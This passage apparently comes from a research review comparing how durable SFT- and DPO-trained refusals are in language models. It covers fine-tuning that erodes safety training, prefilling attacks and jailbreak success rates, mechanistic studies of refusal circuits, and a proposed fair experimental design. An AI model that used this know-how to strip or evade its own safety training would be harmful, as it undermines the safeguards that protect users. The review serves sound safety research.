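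The team focused particularly on biology, where the answer to a legitimate research question can also help someone plan an attack. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two controlled models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness. The judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled models differed in the same direction, so the training method probably explains some of the improvement.

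Safe completions also make the refusal rate less useful for comparing new models with older ones, because a general answer lowers the rate even if the answer reveals nothing dangerous.

The controlled comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible, because safe-completion training changed both the SFT examples and the RL reward. The examples alone might have taught the model to give partial answers, and RL might only have made it do so more consistently. Yuan and colleagues describe RL as the main point of intervention, but they don't report results for a model trained with the new SFT examples and the old reward, or the reverse.

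## Which safety training is easier to undo

Customers often fine-tune a released model for their own work, such as summarizing medical notes or answering bank clients' questions. This later training can weaken refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful, as can later training in the developers' own pipelines.

How long the refusals taught by a training method last is easy to confuse with how much that method weakens refusals a model already has. To measure the first, researchers can teach one model to refuse through SFT and another through DPO, give both the same later training, and compare how many refusals each keeps. To measure the second, they can take two copies of one model, train one on a new task with SFT and the other with DPO, and compare how many refusals each loses. DPO might teach refusals that wear off quickly and still do little damage to existing refusals when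 used for later training.

### Refusals taught by SFT and by DPO

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same later fine-tuning to models safety-trained with SFT and with DPO. They made three safer versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with SFT on 256 safety examples, one with SFT on about 10,000, and one with DPO. None of the three gave a harmful answer to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and tested it again. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

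| Safety training added | Before Alpaca | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 67.0 | 67.9 |

After 100 examples, the DPO version fell between the two SFT versions. After 5,000, it was 0.3 points worse than the larger SFT version, or about one prompt in 330. Guo and colleagues conclude that the weakness doesn't come from any particular training method.

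The results show that DPO doesn't make refusals permanent, but they are weaker evidence that SFT and DPO are equally durable. The two kinds of safety training weren't matched, since SFT ran for five passes over its data at 20 times DPO's learning rate, while DPO ran for two. Every version also started from a model that Meta had already trained to refuse with both SFT and DPO. Attack success ended far above that model's original 6.2%, so the later training removed much of Meta's safety training as well as the team's.

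The later training may also have been too strong to show a slight difference in durability, since it removed most refusals however the model had learned them. For the DPO version, 100 examples did nearly as much damage as 5,000. The same 100 examples cut the original model's accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%.

A gentler test, which updated only a small set of added weights, did separate the models. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success was 2.4% for the original Llama model, 24.5% for the version with 256 safety examples and 11.0% for the version with about 10,000. Both versions had scored perfectly after the extra SFT, yet they then lost more refusals than the model without it. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the version with the most safety data had the lowest attack success, at 31.2%. The team reports no such test for the DPO version, although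 it would have been more informative than the harsher one.

### An explanation based on the last layers

Earlier researchers had blamed lost refusals on a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, selected in two ways. This usually reduced the damage, but attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Conflicting examples therefore can't be the whole cause, which fits the OLMo-2-1B experiment, where the model lost refusals after arithmetic training.

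The team argues instead that safety training mainly changes how the last layers turn a recognition of harm into a refusal, and that later training disrupts this step. To support this, they estimated how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the shift in the model's answers to harmful prompts is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

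Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, where a step of length $\alpha$ produces a shift of $\lambda\alpha^2/2$. If $\lambda$ becomes 11 times larger, the same step produces 11 times the shift. After 100 Alpaca examples, $\lambda$ for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, compared with only about 1.2-fold for science questions in a model trained to answer them.

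This rise may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The team estimated $F$ from the gradients of the log-probability of refusals. Those gradients are generally small when a refusal is already very likely and larger when it isn't, so anything that made refusals less likely would tend to raise $\lambda$.

The team also examined the layers of the version trained on about 10,000 SFT examples. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those for compliance words rose further. This suggests that some of the model's tendency to refuse survived.

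Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. This was almost guaranteed, because after the final layer the model only converts the activation into word scores. The paper reports these internal tests only for the SFT version, so we don't know whether DPO's refusals fail in the same way.

### What earlier studies found inside the models

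By 2024, several studies had suggested that safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities largely in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, less toxic. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights that promote toxic words hardly changed. Many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the model's activations so that they triggered those weights less often. Editing a few weights returned the score to 0.458, which confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text.

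Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spread its changes so thinly because it penalizes movement away from the reference model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and an earlier study found that it concentrated its changes in late layers. If this difference holds generally, refusals trained with one method might be easier to undo than refusals trained with the other. But Lee and colleagues didn't train an SFT model for comparison, and it isn't obvious whether thinly spread changes would be easier or harder to undo.

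Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a more concentrated effect in three 7-billion-parameter models. They copied the activations of about 5% of the neurons from a DPO model into the SFT model it was trained from, as the SFT model generated answers. This gave the SFT model more than 90% of the DPO model's safety score, while copying activations from the same number of random neurons had no effect. However, their version of DPO could only rescale activations in the MLP layers. Ordinary DPO can change any weight, so its effect may be less concentrated.

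In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which trains the model to refuse while lowering the probability of the harmful answer. To control the data exactly, they trained small models on an artificial language whose prompts combined a task with an object. Some combinations were unsafe, much as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are safe.

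SFT, DPO and unlearning all made small changes to the MLP weights that mainly affected unsafe prompts, pushing their activations away from those of safe prompts. DPO and unlearning pushed them further apart than SFT did, and the resulting models were harder to jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks had activations much like those of safe prompts, so the weight changes barely affected them. Even against one of the DPO models, jailbreaks succeeded 31.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the kind.

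Some of DPO's advantage may come from the size of the change rather than the method. Jain and colleagues took the change that SFT had made to the weights, $\Delta W$, and enlarged it:

$$W_{\alpha}=W_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\Delta W,\qquad \alpha>1$$

The SFT model then resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe prompts well. A fair test of durability would therefore need to account for how strongly each method trained the model.

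The study measured resistance to jailbreaks rather than to later training. The team also checked some of its findings on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but only by comparing pretrained models with finished chat models, which can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusals are fragile because safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same prompts, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe in ordinary tests after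 learning little more than how to start a refusal.

Qi and colleagues explain why neither SFT nor RL teaches more than this. People who write SFT examples don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RL, a model that always starts with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written next. DPO does train on complete harmful answers, but its loss depends on the probability of the whole answer. Making the first few tokens very unlikely can lower that probability enough, even if the rest of the answer remains likely once those tokens are written.

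The result for pretrained Llama 2 also weakens one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They found that starting answers with an apology lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version fine-tuned with about 10,000 safety examples. They took this as a sign that the model still had the internal knowledge needed to refuse. But an apology works about as well on a model without safety training, so the drop can't show that anything from that training survived.

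#### Protecting the first five tokens

To test whether the opening tokens also matter for durability, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary tasks, once with SFT and once with a loss that protects the start of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the chat model. A larger $\beta_t$ holds the model closer to that copy at position $t$. If training has already made a token about 2.7 times as likely as it was, the token's weight in the next update falls from 1 to 0.24 with $\beta_t=2$, which the team used for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.95 with $\beta_t=0.1$, which they used after the fifth.

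The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, in percent. Before this training, they were 1.5% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for Gemma.

| New task | Llama 2, SFT | Llama 2, protected | Gemma 1.1, SFT | Gemma 1.1, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing chats | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Grade-school math | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Protecting the opening tokens prevented most of the damage to Llama 2. The model learned two of the tasks almost as well as with ordinary SFT, but its math accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma kept almost all its refusals even with ordinary SFT, so how well safety training lasts can depend heavily on the model and the new task.

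How easily safety training is undone can also depend on the safety data. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 more SFT, in which half of the refusals came after the start of a harmful answer, much as in DOOR. When they later fine-tuned this version on ordinary tasks, it lost fewer refusals than the original did. SFT can therefore produce more durable refusals if its examples show the model refusing after it has begun a harmful answer.

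#### What later studies added

Later work suggests that a model can still detect harm well past the opening words of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm gets stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, and much weaker in the words of the answer itself. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even when this signal is present.

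How far into a response DPO's effect reaches depends on how developers run it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across 200 harmful answers, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. The paper attributes the model's better resistance to prefilling attacks to this deeper suppression. If depth also protects refusals from later training, two versions of DPO could differ in durability as much as DPO and SFT do.

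### Which objective does more damage later

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied the other question, how the choice of objective in later training affects a model that can already refuse. They fine-tuned released chat models on math, engineering, law or cybersecurity, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of data. Besides SFT, DPO and ORPO, they tested three other methods:

- **KL-regularized fine-tuning** adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.
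- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, and uses the label again after training.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds explicit requests for bad behavior to half of the training prompts, so that the model links such behavior to being asked for it.

According to the paper, the objective matters little with small amounts of data, but SFT and DPO do the most damage with larger amounts. The table shows average attack success rates (%) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across all amounts of data and jailbreaks tested, with 95% confidence intervals.

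| Objective | Math | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularized | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

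These averages don't support the claim that SFT and DPO were consistently worse. In engineering, law and cybersecurity, all six intervals overlap. In math, ORPO had the lowest rate, followed by SFT and then DPO. KL-regularized fine-tuning, which the paper describes as protective, had the highest rate, and its interval doesn't overlap SFT's.

The paper's plots are its main evidence that the methods differ with the largest amounts of data, and averaging over all amounts could hide such a difference. But KL regularization's average is three points higher than SFT's, and it should be lower if the methods start out about equal and KL regularization then does better. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it may have had very little effect.

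ORPO's safety advantage in math is better supported, but its math accuracy was lower. With 800,000 tokens, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and a math accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. ORPO may have preserved more refusals partly because the model learned less math.

The training data wasn't quite equal either. The rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, so these two methods used safety information that SFT didn't. DPO gained surprisingly little from this. This may be because the paper's formula for DPO, and perhaps its code, leaves out the frozen reference model.

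Thede and colleagues found a much larger gap between SFT and DPO. Averaged over many abilities, scores fell by 12.66% after SFT on legal or medical data and by 2.43% after DPO. When the team repeated DPO under matched conditions, scores still fell by only 2.71%, so differences in the data probably don't explain most of the gap.

Refusals didn't follow this average. On the legal data, DPO reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models. SFT made Llama and Gemma models much more likely to refuse requests that merely lacked some information. A method that changes a model less overall can still remove refusals, so these results don't show that DPO is the safer choice for later training.

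### Restoring lost refusals

Guo and colleagues found that lost refusals were easy to restore. For models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Bianchi and colleagues needed far more, in the hundreds, for their larger training mix. The small number of examples needed suggests that the models had kept something from their earlier safety training, and is better evidence of this than the effect of starting with an apology.

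The restored models may have become too cautious, but the team didn't test them on harmless requests that look harmful. Most scores on general benchmarks changed little, though accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts, fell from 66.5% to 55.8% in the Llama version with about 10,000 safety examples.

These repairs used SFT, but *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO generally restored lost safety better than supervised methods, with some loss of general ability.

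### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare how easily refusals trained with SFT and DPO can be undone, researchers would need to start with two copies of a base model that has had no safety training and give both the same general SFT. They would then train one copy with SFT on prompts paired with refusals, and the other with DPO on the same prompts and refusals, using harmful answers as the rejected responses. They would stop training when both copies refused the same share of harmful prompts and the same share of harmless ones.

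The researchers should match the copies at a refusal rate below 100%, because two models that refuse every request can still differ greatly in how close they are to complying. They should also record how far the weights moved and how far into an answer the training had an effect. Otherwise, one copy's safety training might be harder to undo only because it was stronger.

The researchers would then give both copies identical further training, with the same data, number of updates and adjustable weights. They would need to repeat this with several amounts of training, starting with very little, and with several random seeds. They would measure how many refusals each copy lost and how well it learned the new task, since a model that learns less may also forget less.

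Comparing how much later SFT and DPO weaken a model's refusals requires starting with identical copies of one model that already refuses harmful requests. One copy should be trained with SFT and the other with DPO, using the same good answers to a new task. DPO's rejected answers should be worse at the task but equally harmless, so that they don't provide extra safety training. Ai2 came close to this design when it compared further SFT with DPO on Olmo 3, but it didn't measure refusals.
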